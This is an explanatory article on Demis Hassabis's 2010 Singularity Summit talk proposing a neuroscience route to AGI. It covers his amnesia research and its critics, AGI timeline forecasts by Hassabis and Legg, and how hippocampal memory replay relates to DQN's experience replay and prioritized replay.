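# Demis Hassabis's 2010 Singularity Summit talk on a neuroscience route to AGI

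## The 2010 talk, its occasion and the surviving record

On 14 August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist and former video game designer from London, gave a talk in San Francisco on how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He thought researchers should copy the brain's algorithms rather than copy its wiring or continue the older project of writing out the rules of thought by hand. Three months later he founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014.

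Hassabis started from systems neuroscience, the study of how brain regions and circuits work together to produce functions such as memory, above the level of single cells and molecules. In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview published two days before the talk, he said this would set him apart from the other AGI speakers at the conference.

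### The Singularity Summit

The Singularity Summit was the annual conference of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the institute's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Summit at Stanford in 2006. "Singularity" here means the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and technological change becomes extremely fast. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word this way in a 1993 paper for NASA.

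The 2010 Summit ran for two days at the Hyatt Regency, in a ballroom that seated 1,100, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2010). The institute's president, Michael Vassar, announced a shift that year towards neuroscience, bioscience and ways of raising human intelligence, so Hassabis, a memory researcher, was a less unusual choice than he might have been at an ordinary AI meeting. More than twenty people spoke. Kurzweil talked about reverse-engineering the brain, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about using AI against aging. Other speakers included Irene Pepperberg, who studies intelligence in parrots, and James Randi, a stage magician and professional sceptic.

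An advance outline by We Blog the World (2010) listed Hassabis on the first day, among speakers on how close science was to understanding the brain. Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, thought it was very close, while the biologist Dennis Bray thought it was still far off. Right after the Summit, the same hotel hosted a satellite conference called Advancing Substrate-Independent Minds, which the blog post *Singularity Summit in San Francisco, 14-15August* (2010) advertised alongside the main programme. A substrate-independent mind is one that could run on something other than a brain. One possible way to create one is whole-brain emulation, which means reproducing a brain's physical network in a computer. In his talk, Hassabis argued against whole-brain emulation as a route to AGI.

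In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, the journalist Hal Hodson found the titles of the other talks rather messianic ("Replacing Our Bodies" was one) and Hassabis's title underwhelming by comparison.

### Hassabis before DeepMind

Hodson also recounts Hassabis's early life and career. Hassabis was born in north London in 1976, and at 13 he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He finished school two years early, in 1992, and joined the games company Bullfrog Productions, where he wrote *Theme Park*, an amusement park simulation that sold 15 million copies. He then studied computer science at Cambridge.

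In 1998 Hassabis started a game studio, Elixir. Its big project, a political simulation called *Republic: The Revolution*, came out in cut-down form to lukewarm reviews. Other games flopped, and he closed the studio in April 2005. The same year he began a PhD in neuroscience at University College London. He told The Kurzweil Library that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint" for AGI.

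Charles Matthews, a Go player who mentored Hassabis at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis was already planning a route to AI at 20 and probably ran Elixir to learn how to manage a company. He may be right, but friends often tell such stories after someone has succeeded, and this one conveniently presents a failed business as deliberate preparation.

By the summer of 2010, Hassabis was a research fellow at the university's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Neuroscientists knew him best for one experiment on amnesia.

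### The amnesia study and its critics

The hippocampus is a brain structure needed for forming memories of events, and damage to it on both sides of the brain can cause amnesia. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked whether people with this amnesia also lose the ability to imagine things that never happened.

The researchers tested five men with damage to both hippocampi and ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. An examiner read out a short cue, such as one beginning "Imagine you're lying on a white sandy beach", and the participant described the scene in as much detail as he could, without using a real memory. A card on the desk reminded him of the task. Each man described seven everyday settings, such as a pub, a museum or a forest, and three possible events in his own future, such as next Christmas.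 The researchers then combined the amount of detail, the participant's own ratings, a measure of the scene's spatial coherence and a scorer's judgement of quality into one index from 0 to 60.

| Measure | Patients (mean) | Controls (mean) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall richness (0–60) | 27.54 | 45.06 | 0.002 |
| Spatial references | 2.38 | 5.28 | 0.002 |
| Thoughts, emotions and actions | 2.76 | 5.52 | 0.001 |
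| Spatial coherence | 0.10 | 3.68 | 0.007 |
| Scorer's judgement of quality (0–10) | 3.88 | 7.13 | 0.004 |
| Participant's sense of being there (1–5) | 3.46 | 3.65 | 0.65 |

The patients could name things one might find on a beach or in a pub, but they mostly lacked a place to put them in. They tended to report separate images, while the controls reported a whole scene. Yet the patients felt as present in their scenes as the controls did and rated the task no harder. To check whether they only lacked details to imagine with, the researchers gave one patient photographs, sounds and smells. His scores did not improve. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus may supply the spatial setting that holds an experience together, whether a person is remembering or imagining it.

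*Science* counted this and related work among its top ten discoveries of 2007. But the study has some obvious weaknesses. It tested only five patients, and the main scorer knew who they were. A second scorer, who did not know, rechecked only two of the fifteen participants, though the two scorers' ratings did not differ significantly. One patient, P01, had no trouble imagining scenes despite his amnesia. Leaving him out did not change which results were significant, and the researchers suggested that he had enough working hippocampal tissue left to do the task.

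The result mattered because it conflicted with the traditional view that the hippocampus is needed for a memory only until the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, can support it alone. Neuroscientists think general knowledge builds up slowly in the neocortex over many experiences, so on this view a person without a hippocampus should still be able to imagine a generic beach. Four of the five patients did badly at this kind of task.

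Larry Squire, whose earlier review Hassabis and colleagues had cited for the traditional view, got the opposite result with van der Horst and other colleagues in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future* (2010). They tested five patients with damage to both hippocampi and a sixth with large lesions of the medial temporal lobe, the wider region that contains the hippocampus. All six could imagine plausible events in their near future and had intact memories of the remote past. Their recent memories were worse, and much worse in the sixth patient. Squire and colleagues took this as a sign that imagining the future does not depend on the hippocampus. The paper went out for review on 30 August 2010, sixteen days after Hassabis's talk, and appeared in November.

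Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire, the senior researcher on the 2007 study, replied in the same journal in 2011, and Squire, McDuff and Frascino answered them that year in *Reply to Maguire and Hassabis*. *Scenes, Spaces, and Memory Traces*, a later review from Maguire's group, attributes the conflicting results to Squire's patients having lost far fewer memories of their own lives than such patients usually do. On this account, if remembering one's life requires constructing scenes, patients who can still remember their lives should also be able to construct scenes. The review adds that several other laboratories have found the imagination deficit in patients with much more severe amnesia.

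This answer seems reasonable, and the replications are strong evidence. But it risks being circular, because a defender of the theory can say that any patient who imagines normally has a hippocampus that still works well enough. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, described a second exception, Jon, who had had amnesia since early in life and had lost half the volume of both hippocampi but could still imagine scenes. Scans of both Jon and P01 showed activity in the remaining hippocampal tissue, which gives the answer some independent support. Differences between the tasks don't obviously explain the disagreement, since future events and invented scenes produced the same pattern in the 2007 study. The groups on each side had five or six patients, so the exact extent of each person's damage could easily determine the results.

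Hodson also writes that in 2018 a team of Australian researchers called the findings of Hassabis's PhD into question. He seems to be referring to a University of Queensland experiment that tested whether a brain scan can reveal where a person is standing from activity in the hippocampus. The team found no evidence that it can. If that is the right paper, it concerns a different line of Hassabis's work and doesn't challenge the amnesia result.

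### Thiel's money and the founding of DeepMind

According to Hodson, Hassabis also came to San Francisco because he needed a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the Summit. Hodson writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation and that the lecture was "an alibi." Hassabis's opening slide had a blue swirl in the lower-right corner with the word "DeepMind" under it. Hodson says this was the company's first public appearance.

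Thiel was a promising investor to approach because he had said at the previous year's Summit that his biggest worry about the Singularity was that it would take too long to arrive. DeepMind went on to raise £2m, including £1.4m from Thiel.

Anyone can check the logo against the video of the talk. The motive is harder to verify because Hassabis turned down Hodson's interview requests and, Hodson writes, has never explained why he wanted Thiel in particular. Hodson relied on 25 other people, most of whom spoke anonymously.

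As the LessWrong post *Book review* summarises Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI. By late 2012 he had stopped because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, though the reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description for 2012. Mallaby also writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". That fits Hodson's account that he came to the Summit for an investor, but it doesn't follow that the lecture was only a pretext. Hassabis had spent five years on the science behind it, and he was telling investors much the same thing in private. In a conversation at Stanford reported by McDowell (2026), he recalled that people were "quite confused" when he pitched a two-step plan in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything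 else.

Hodson dates the official founding to 15 November 2010, which would mean that the company whose logo was on the slide did not yet formally exist. Hassabis's co-founders were Mustafa Suleyman, whom he had known since his school days, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander he had met at University College London. Legg was also on the Summit programme, with a talk about universal measures of intelligence. The new company concentrated on techniques including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. When Google paid $600m for DeepMind in January 2014, Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return, according to Hodson.

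### What survives of the talk

The best record is the video, which the organisers put online after the Summit under the title "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Hodson calls the talk "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Both titles almost certainly refer to the same lecture.

The video mostly shows Hassabis and cuts to his slides only now and then. One viewer complained in 2010 that at 13 minutes 52 seconds Hassabis is explaining a graph that viewers can't see, and could not find the slides online. One attendee's notes on the slides supply some of what the video leaves out, but they are in shorthand. No transcript seems to be public.

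Hodson directly quotes only the first sentence of the lecture, in which Hassabis began "So today I'm going to be talking about different approaches to building…", stalled, and then said "AGI". The rest of Hodson's account is paraphrase, including the remark that studying the brain's wiring is like opening up a computer to find out how Excel works. Most of the direct quotations from that August come from the Kurzweil Library interview, but Hassabis gave it over Skype from London before the event, so it is evidence of what he planned to say. Most written accounts of the talk itself rely on notes or paraphrase.

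## The case for copying the brain's algorithms, and how long it was expected to take

Hassabis argued for his approach largely by ruling out the two that other researchers were already trying. One was symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules and logic for a machine to follow. By Hodson's account, Hassabis told the Summit that this approach had been popular in the 1980s and 1990s but hadn't produced the results researchers wanted. He thought the brain's mental architecture was too subtle to describe in rules.

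Programs of this kind are brittle, meaning that they fail in cases their programmers didn't foresee. They are also laborious to extend, since someone has to write a rule for each new case and make sure it doesn't clash with the old ones. Hassabis gave an example in the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in June 2026. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on hand-written chess knowledge and brute-force search. Hassabis was more impressed by Kasparov, who could compete with the machine and also speak five languages and drive a car. He added that Deep Blue's approach never worked for Go, because strong Go players rely on patterns and intuition, which are very hard to turn into rules.

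Whole-brain emulation avoids this problem, because a good enough copy of a brain should be intelligent even if nobody understands why. Hassabis objected that it would take far too long. In Hodson's paraphrase, he compared the job in scale to mapping every star in the universe. That is a big exaggeration, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, fewer than the number of stars in our galaxy. He also thought emulation researchers were studying the brain at the wrong level. His remark about Excel made this point, since someone who traced every transistor in the computer would still not know how a spreadsheet works.

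The Excel comparison is a good argument against brain mapping as a way to understand intelligence, but a much weaker one against emulation as a way to build it. A perfect copy of the computer would run Excel even if its maker didn't understand the program, though a copy that nobody understood would be hard to improve. So the case against emulation as a route to AGI rests mostly on how long it would take.

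### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full account of any information-processing system must cover its goal, its method and its physical realisation. Hassabis's proposal concerns the method. He told The Kurzweil Library that he wanted to know which algorithms the brain uses, and was not interested in how it carries them out with "spiking neurons or synapses, or specific neurochemicals".

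Learning to predict rewards is a good example, because researchers know something about it at all three levels.

| Marr's level | What it covers | Example: learning to predict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The goal | Estimate how much reward will follow from the present situation |
| Algorithmic | The method | Make a guess, then correct it by a fraction of each error |
| Implementational | The physical parts | Dopamine neurons in a brain, or numbers in a computer's memory |

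One such method is temporal difference learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward it expects from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it works out its error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then adds a fraction α of that error to its old estimate, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

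Suppose an animal hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, after which nothing else happens. At first it expects nothing from the tone, so the error is 1. If α is 0.1, its estimate for the tone rises to 0.1. The next time, the error is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 0.19. After many repetitions, the estimate is close to 1 and the error close to zero. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about −1.

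Dopamine neurons behave much like δ. They fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly, hardly respond once the animal has learned to expect it, and fire below their normal rate when expected juice doesn't come. A programmer can use the same method without any dopamine, or pursue the same goal with a different method, such as waiting until the end of each trial and averaging the total reward. We therefore can't infer which method a brain uses just from knowing its goal, and the chemistry of dopamine alone doesn't explain what the firing is for.

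This is an awkward example of copying the brain, though, because much of the algorithm went from computer science to neuroscience. Psychologists studying animal learning had the original idea, but machine-learning researchers developed it, and DeepMind (2017) credits their later work with helping neuroscientists make sense of dopamine firing.

### Searching near a design that works

Hassabis also argued for taking algorithms from the brain rather than inventing new ones, by treating the problem as a search through an enormous space of possible designs for a thinking machine. If many of the designs would work, researchers could start almost anywhere and expect to find one, but if very few would, it makes sense to start near a design that already works, and the brain is the only one known. He still relied on this premise in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis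 transcribed, calling the brain "the only existence proof we have" that general intelligence is possible.

Shane Legg, Hassabis's future co-founder, had made a similar argument eight months before the Summit. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, reviewed his yearly AI predictions on his blog and argued with readers in the comments. People had often told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but he thought the brain's use of temporal difference learning was a good hint that they were wrong. As such hints accumulate, he wrote, the space in which a working design is known to exist "contracts exponentially". For example, if each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten independent hints leave about a thousandth of them.

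But this only means that the small remaining region contains at least one working design. Designs outside it might also work, and some might be easier to build. If the brain uses temporal difference learning, then that method is compatible with general intelligence, but another method might do better. One reader told Legg that he had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI, although hippocampus research had given him at least one new idea.

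It's also hard to say how rare working designs are. In 2010 the main evidence was that decades of AI research hadn't found one, but researchers had tried only a few kinds of design, on computers far weaker than today's.

If working designs are very rare, that alone favours emulation over copying the brain's algorithms, because the design closest to a brain is an exact copy of one. Hassabis's case therefore also depends on the claim that emulation takes too long. A design that departs from an exact copy also isn't guaranteed to work. He told The Kurzweil Library that the brain has its own constraints, and that silicon might need a different implementation of the same algorithms. That seems right, but those constraints probably shaped the algorithms too. Neurons fire hundreds of times a second, as Legg pointed out to another reader, while a processor runs through billions of cycles. A method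 that suits huge numbers of slow cells may work poorly on a fast chip.

So the argument is a decent reason to look first at algorithms similar to the brain's, especially for someone with no better idea of where to start. It doesn't show how large that range of algorithms is, or when researchers should give up and look elsewhere.

### Combining neuroscience with machine learning

Hassabis proposed a hybrid approach in which researchers would use machine learning wherever it already worked and turn to neuroscience where it didn't. In the Kurzweil interview, he named the gap as conceptual knowledge, the abstract knowledge that lies between raw perception and symbols. He said machine learning had no good algorithm for getting from an image to an idea such as what a city is, or how tall or heavy something is. He and his colleagues at University College London were using methods ranging from brain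 imaging to single-cell recordings to find out how the brain does this, and they planned to build the resulting algorithms into an AGI system.

One example he gave was HMAX, a visual recognition system that Tomaso Poggio developed at MIT. HMAX follows the layered processing of the brain's visual system without reproducing its cells in detail. On stage, his main example was memory replay, the reactivation of recent experiences during sleep or rest.

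Legg thought neuroscientists already had a fairly good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack" and expected neuroscientists who studied it to be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine-learning methods such as deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, would become good enough within ten years to do the cortex's job in an AGI. Conceptual knowledge is usually thought to depend largely on the cortex, so the two future co-founders disagreed about how to solve the hardest part of the problem, with Hassabis looking to neuroscience and Legg to machine learning.

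Legg was closer to what happened. At Stanford in 2026, Hassabis said the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was probably how well transformers, the networks behind today's language models, had learned language. They learned it from internet text, without having to act in the world.

### Inspiration, validation and two objectors

In 2012 *Nature* marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth with a set of short comments on whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. Hassabis and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, took opposite sides. Hassabis, who was by then running DeepMind, signed his comment as a neuroscientist at University College London.

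Hassabis complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of algorithms, and he expected neuroscience to help them in two ways. First, it could inspire new algorithms and architectures, for example through the study of grid cells, which help animals navigate, or the layers of cells that process vision. Second, it could help validate algorithms that AI researchers already have. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses one of these algorithms, it becomes more plausible that the algorithm could be part of a general AI system. Legg's defence of reinforcement learning is an example of this second use.

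Finding an algorithm in the brain is a reason to keep working on it, but failing to find it there is only weak evidence against it, because a computer can do things that neurons can't.

Hassabis also wanted AI researchers to run neuroscience experiments themselves, on questions such as how people acquire conceptual knowledge. He thought knowing how they do would let a language system connect its symbols to sensory reality. By 2026 he had come to think language contains more of this grounding than linguists probably assumed, and that models get some of it indirectly from the people who rate their answers.

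Brooks thought the exchange between brain science and computing had reached a dead end. Turing based his 1936 theory of computation on a person calculating with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled networks of neurons as circuits of logic gates and compared them with Turing's machine. Brooks wrote that computational neuroscientists have since assumed that the brain is a computer, and that AI researchers now want to model computers on this view of the brain. He doubted that the view was accurate. Animals respond to changing stimuli over long periods, and their responses alter the surroundings they respond to next. A social insect, for example, behaves differently depending on the structure of the nest it has helped to build.

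This is a serious problem for validation. Legg reported evidence that the brain's reward system uses "actor-critic, Q-learning and also Sarsa type mechanisms", and all three names come from machine learning. If neuroscientists interpret the brain with algorithms borrowed from computer science, it's not very surprising that they find them there. Hassabis could fairly reply that the borrowed theory made predictions about dopamine that could have failed. The objection applies much less to inspiration, because an algorithm that works in a machine is useful even if the neuroscience behind it is wrong.

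The Cambridge biologist Dennis Bray also contributed to the *Nature* piece. He had debated Terry Sejnowski at the 2010 Summit on "Will we soon realistically emulate biological systems?", a session listed in *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010). In *Nature* he wrote that a single synapse contains hundreds of different proteins, so it was naive to represent one with a line of code, and that nobody knew the circuitry of any brain region well enough to reproduce it. He concluded that reproducing the human brain, with its sense of self, would require materials other than silicon.

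Hassabis could accept nearly all of this, since he wasn't trying to reproduce a brain. Two of Bray's other points are harder for him to accept. One is that mind and brain, unlike software and hardware, are not distinct entities. If Bray is right, it may not be possible to separate the brain's algorithms cleanly from its biology and copy them. Reward learning suggests that at least some of what the brain does can be separated from its chemistry, although reward learning is fairly simple and may not be typical.

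Bray also pointed to Watson, the IBM program that beat two human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and whose design wasn't based on the human brain. He thought engineers who want more intelligent machines should carry on with copper and silicon. Hassabis could answer, as he did about Deep Blue, that Watson was good at only one thing. That answer was strong in 2012 but is weaker now that language models, which owe little to the detailed study of the brain, can do a very wide range of things.

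### Fifty years for emulation

The Kurzweil Library asked Hassabis about emulation, referring to IBM's SyNAPSE and the Blue Brain project at the Swiss university EPFL. He replied that AGI by such methods was "at least 50 years away". One attendee noted a different claim from the talk two days later, that mapping the whole brain would take 50 years.

A map is only the first stage of an emulation. Someone would still have to turn it into a working simulation and check that the simulation behaved like the original. The 50 years in the notes is an estimate for the map, while the 50 years in the interview is a minimum for the finished machine. The two claims are compatible if Hassabis thought mapping was the slow part. Legg was also unexcited about maps, because he expected much more detailed wiring information soon and thought it would not be "all that enlightening" by itself.

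The earliest date under either claim is about 2060. Neuroscientists have so far mapped much smaller things. The FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons, in 2024, and the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 2025. A wiring diagram also leaves out most of the chemistry that Bray was worried about. Sixteen years after the talk, the 50-year estimate doesn't look too pessimistic, although AI could speed up the remaining work a lot.

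### Forecasts for AGI by other routes

The written accounts of the talk give no date for the route Hassabis favoured. The closest forecast from the time is Legg's, from December 2009. For ten years Legg had predicted that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025, adding that sceptics would deny it when it came. In the 2009 forecast, he still thought about 2025 was the most likely year, but the chance he gave to the 2030s raised his average to 2028. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

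He started from computing power. The fastest supercomputers had been improving exponentially for 50 years, and he expected them to reach about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. They reached 10^18 in 2022. One reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts. Legg answered that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed. At a tenth of the speed, each core uses a hundredth of the power, so a hundred slow cores use the same power as one fast core and can do ten times the work, if the problem can be divided well among them.

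He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He was optimistic that someone would, because he saw the brain as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with a reinforcement learning system that scientists were quickly coming to understand.

Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, thought the 90% range was far too confident. He said that other people who knew as much about AI and neuroscience gave very different dates, and that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". I think most forecasters would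 side with Shulman, because a handful of like-minded colleagues is poor support for such a narrow range.

Hassabis returned to these predictions in the 2026 Stebbings interview, which 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) apparently dates to April. He said there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. Asked whether that was sooner than he used to think, he said not really. He said Legg had written blog posts about AGI around 2010 and "we predicted it would take around 20 years", so they were "pretty much on track". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* credits the 20-year prediction to Legg alone.

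Twenty years from 2010 is 2030. Legg's post gave a most likely date 15 years away, which has already passed, and an average 18 years away. "Around 20" is a fair rounding of the average but a loose one of the most likely date. The post is evidence only of what Legg thought. Hassabis may well have agreed with him in 2010, but the evidence for that is Hassabis's recollection 16 years later.

Legg's predicted dates have held up better than his reasons. He expected that computing power would not be the problem, but Hassabis told Stebbings that it is now the biggest bottleneck, both for larger models and for testing new ideas. Legg did foresee that more computing power would help researchers search for algorithms.

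Hassabis shortened his AGI timeline during 2026. At Stanford he put AGI at about 2030, plus or minus a year. By October he expected it in two to three years, roughly 2028 to 2029, according to Kanchwala's (2026) *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* profile. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Kanchwala cautions that outlets disagree about his earlier timelines, some of which were longer.

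## Memory replay, from the hippocampus to Atari-playing programs

In the talk, Hassabis sorted knowledge into three levels. Perceptual knowledge, such as the look of a particular street, comes straight from the senses. Symbolic knowledge is what people put into words or logic, such as the sentence "Paris is a city". Conceptual knowledge lies between the two and includes the idea of a city, which gives the word its meaning. AI researchers already had programs that recognised images and programs that reasoned with symbols, so Hassabis wanted to use neuroscience to supply the missing conceptual level.

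Hassabis thought the brain manages this step partly by replaying its memories. The hippocampus stores an event after a single exposure. During sleep it replays recent events much faster than they happened, and it replays rewarding or striking events more often than dull ones. The neocortex learns from these replays, so the mix of events it learns from differs from the mix that actually occurred. Hodson paraphrases Hassabis as saying that the brain replays experiences "in order to derive general principles" and that AI researchers should emulate this.

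Suppose an animal finds food on one trip in a hundred. From raw experience, its neocortex gets one success for every 99 failures. If the hippocampus replays the successful trip 30 times as often as each of the others, successes make up nearly a quarter of the replays. The neocortex then has more chances to learn what matters about a success, which could be the start of a concept. The drawback is that replay distorts how often things seem to happen, so an animal that judged its chances from replays alone would expect food on almost one trip in four.

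### Replay in the hippocampus

There is good evidence that replay happens and helps animals learn. Neuroscientists first found it in rats by recording place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in one spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another, so researchers can read its path from the order of firing.

Wittkuhn, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Replay in minds and machines*, trace the discovery of replay. David Marr, whose three levels Hassabis borrowed, proposed in 1971 that reactivation could help move recent memories into a more permanent store. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded many cells at once and found that those that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Later recordings showed whole sequences repeating in order. A sequence lasts a fraction of a second but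 covers several seconds of running, according to Kurth-Nelson and Dabney (2019), in *Replay in biological and artificial neural networks*.

Recordings alone can't show whether replay is useful, so experimenters disrupted rats' brain activity whenever they detected replay. The rats became much worse at learning a new task. The same disruption mistimed by 200 milliseconds had no effect, so the disturbance itself probably didn't cause the impairment. The first of these studies appeared in 2009 and 2010, shortly before the talk. Annabelle Singer and Loren Frank also reported in 2009 that rewards increase reactivation in the hippocampus, which supports Hassabis's claim that replay is selective.

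Rats also replay their paths while awake. In 2006, David Foster and Wilson had found that they do this backwards, during pauses after a run. Hassabis later co-authored a 2015 study in which rats' place cells fired in sequences representing paths to a reward through places the animals had seen but never explored. This means replay can include events that never happened, which fits with his earlier work on imagination.

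The evidence that replay creates concepts was much weaker. These experiments were about routes through mazes, and a rat that replays a route may be learning only the route. Kurth-Nelson and Dabney acknowledge that abstract concepts are hard to study in rodents.

### Complementary learning systems

The main argument for the link to concepts came from a 1995 theory by James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly. They started from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose one task when it then trains only on another. Suppose a network has learned that birds fly, and its trainers then show it nothing but penguins. It learns about penguins quickly, but the same changes damage what it had learned about robins. If the trainers mix penguins in with the old examples, it learns more slowly but keeps its earlier knowledge.

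McClelland and his co-authors proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by having two learning systems. The hippocampus records new events quickly, while the neocortex changes slowly. Replay presents new events to the neocortex many times, mixed in with other experience. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a gradual transfer of information during sleep or rest.

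Slow, mixed training also helps a network find what many examples have in common, which could be where concepts come from. A brain that replayed its memories at random, without favouring rewarding events, would still mix them and get much of the protection against forgetting. Hassabis's version put more emphasis on which memories are replayed. In 2016, he, Dharshan Kumaran and McClelland took this further in an update of the theory, arguing that replay lets the brain give more weight to experiences that matter for its goals.

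### How DQN uses replay

DeepMind used a form of replay in DQN, the program that made the company famous. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2013 preprint by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, introduced the program. DQN's neural network takes in the last four frames of a game and estimates Q(s, a), the future reward that will follow each possible action a in the current situation s. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to keep exploring.

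It learns by Q-learning, a form of temporal difference learning that values actions as well as situations. After taking action a in situation s, it receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. It then works out a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

"Max" picks the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′, and γ again makes distant rewards count for less. The program adjusts its network slightly to reduce (y − Q(s, a))². For example, suppose the program values moving left in *Breakout* at 0.5. It moves left, scores nothing, and reaches a situation whose best action it values at 0.9. If γ is 0.99, the target y is about 0.89, so the program raises its estimate for moving left.

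The simplest reinforcement learning programs learn from each step once and then discard it. Mnih and colleagues gave two reasons this works badly with a deep network. First, most deep learning methods assume that training examples are independent, but consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical. Second, the program's actions affect the data it gets. If it currently rates moving left as the best action, most of its examples come from the left side of the screen, and they shift to the right if that rating changes. This feedback can leave the network stuck with a bad strategy or make its estimates diverge.

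DQN instead stores each step (s, a, r, s′) in a memory that holds the most recent million steps. For each update, it draws 32 of them at random. These come from many different games and from times when the program played differently, so no single stretch of play dominates the update.

The 2013 version beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. It averaged 168 points on *Breakout*, where the human scored 31, but only 1,705 on *Seaquest*, where the human scored 28,010. Mnih and colleagues thought the games it played worst were harder because they require long-term strategies.

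A fuller account, covering 49 games, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. By then DQN also calculated its targets with an older copy of its network, which it refreshed only occasionally so that the targets didn't change with every update. The paper includes tests on five games with replay, the older copy, or both removed.

| Game | Replay and older copy | Replay only | Older copy only | Neither |
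|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| *Enduro* | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| *River Raid* | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Removing only replay cut the scores by between 61% and 97%. In *From Pixels to Actions*, an article announcing the results, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called this "a severe deterioration in performance". The older copy also mattered, more so than replay on *Seaquest*. The older copy was an engineering fix, and the paper offered no counterpart for it in the brain.

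The test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from shuffling the steps and how much from using each one several times. A later result suggests variety mattered a lot. In 2016, Mnih and others at DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games without replay memory by running several copies of each program at once. The copies were in different parts of the game at any moment, so their combined updates were varied enough to keep learning stable.

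The *Nature* paper called experience replay "biologically inspired" and suggested that the hippocampus may do something similar. It proposed that replay might update the brain's estimates of future reward through the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures involved in learning from reward. That closely matches what DQN does, but it has little to do with how replay might help the neocortex form a concept, which was its role in the talk.

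### Replaying surprising steps more often

The hippocampus seems to be selective about which memories it replays, whereas DQN drew its memories at random. Later in 2015, Schaul, Quan and colleagues at DeepMind made DQN's replay selective too, in *Prioritized Experience Replay*.

Schaul and colleagues showed the problem with a toy game in which the player must choose the right one of two actions at every step, and a single mistake ends the game. With ten steps, random play succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The program has one useful memory among a huge number of failures, and random draws rarely pick it. In simulations of this game, replaying the best memory each time made learning exponentially faster. A real program can't identify the best memory, so they needed another way to choose.

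They used the prediction error, the gap between the target and the program's estimate. Each stored step i gets a priority pᵢ equal to the size of its error when the program last trained on it, plus a small constant so that no step drops out completely. New steps start with the highest priority. The chance of drawing step i is then:

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

The exponent α controls how strongly priority affects sampling. Suppose four memories have priorities of 1, 1, 1 and 5. If α is 0, sampling is uniform and each memory has a 1/4 chance of being drawn. If α is 1, the last memory's chance rises to 5/8. At 0.6, the setting Schaul and colleagues chose for this version on Atari, it is about 47%. They also tried a version that ranks the memories by error and ignores how large the errors are.

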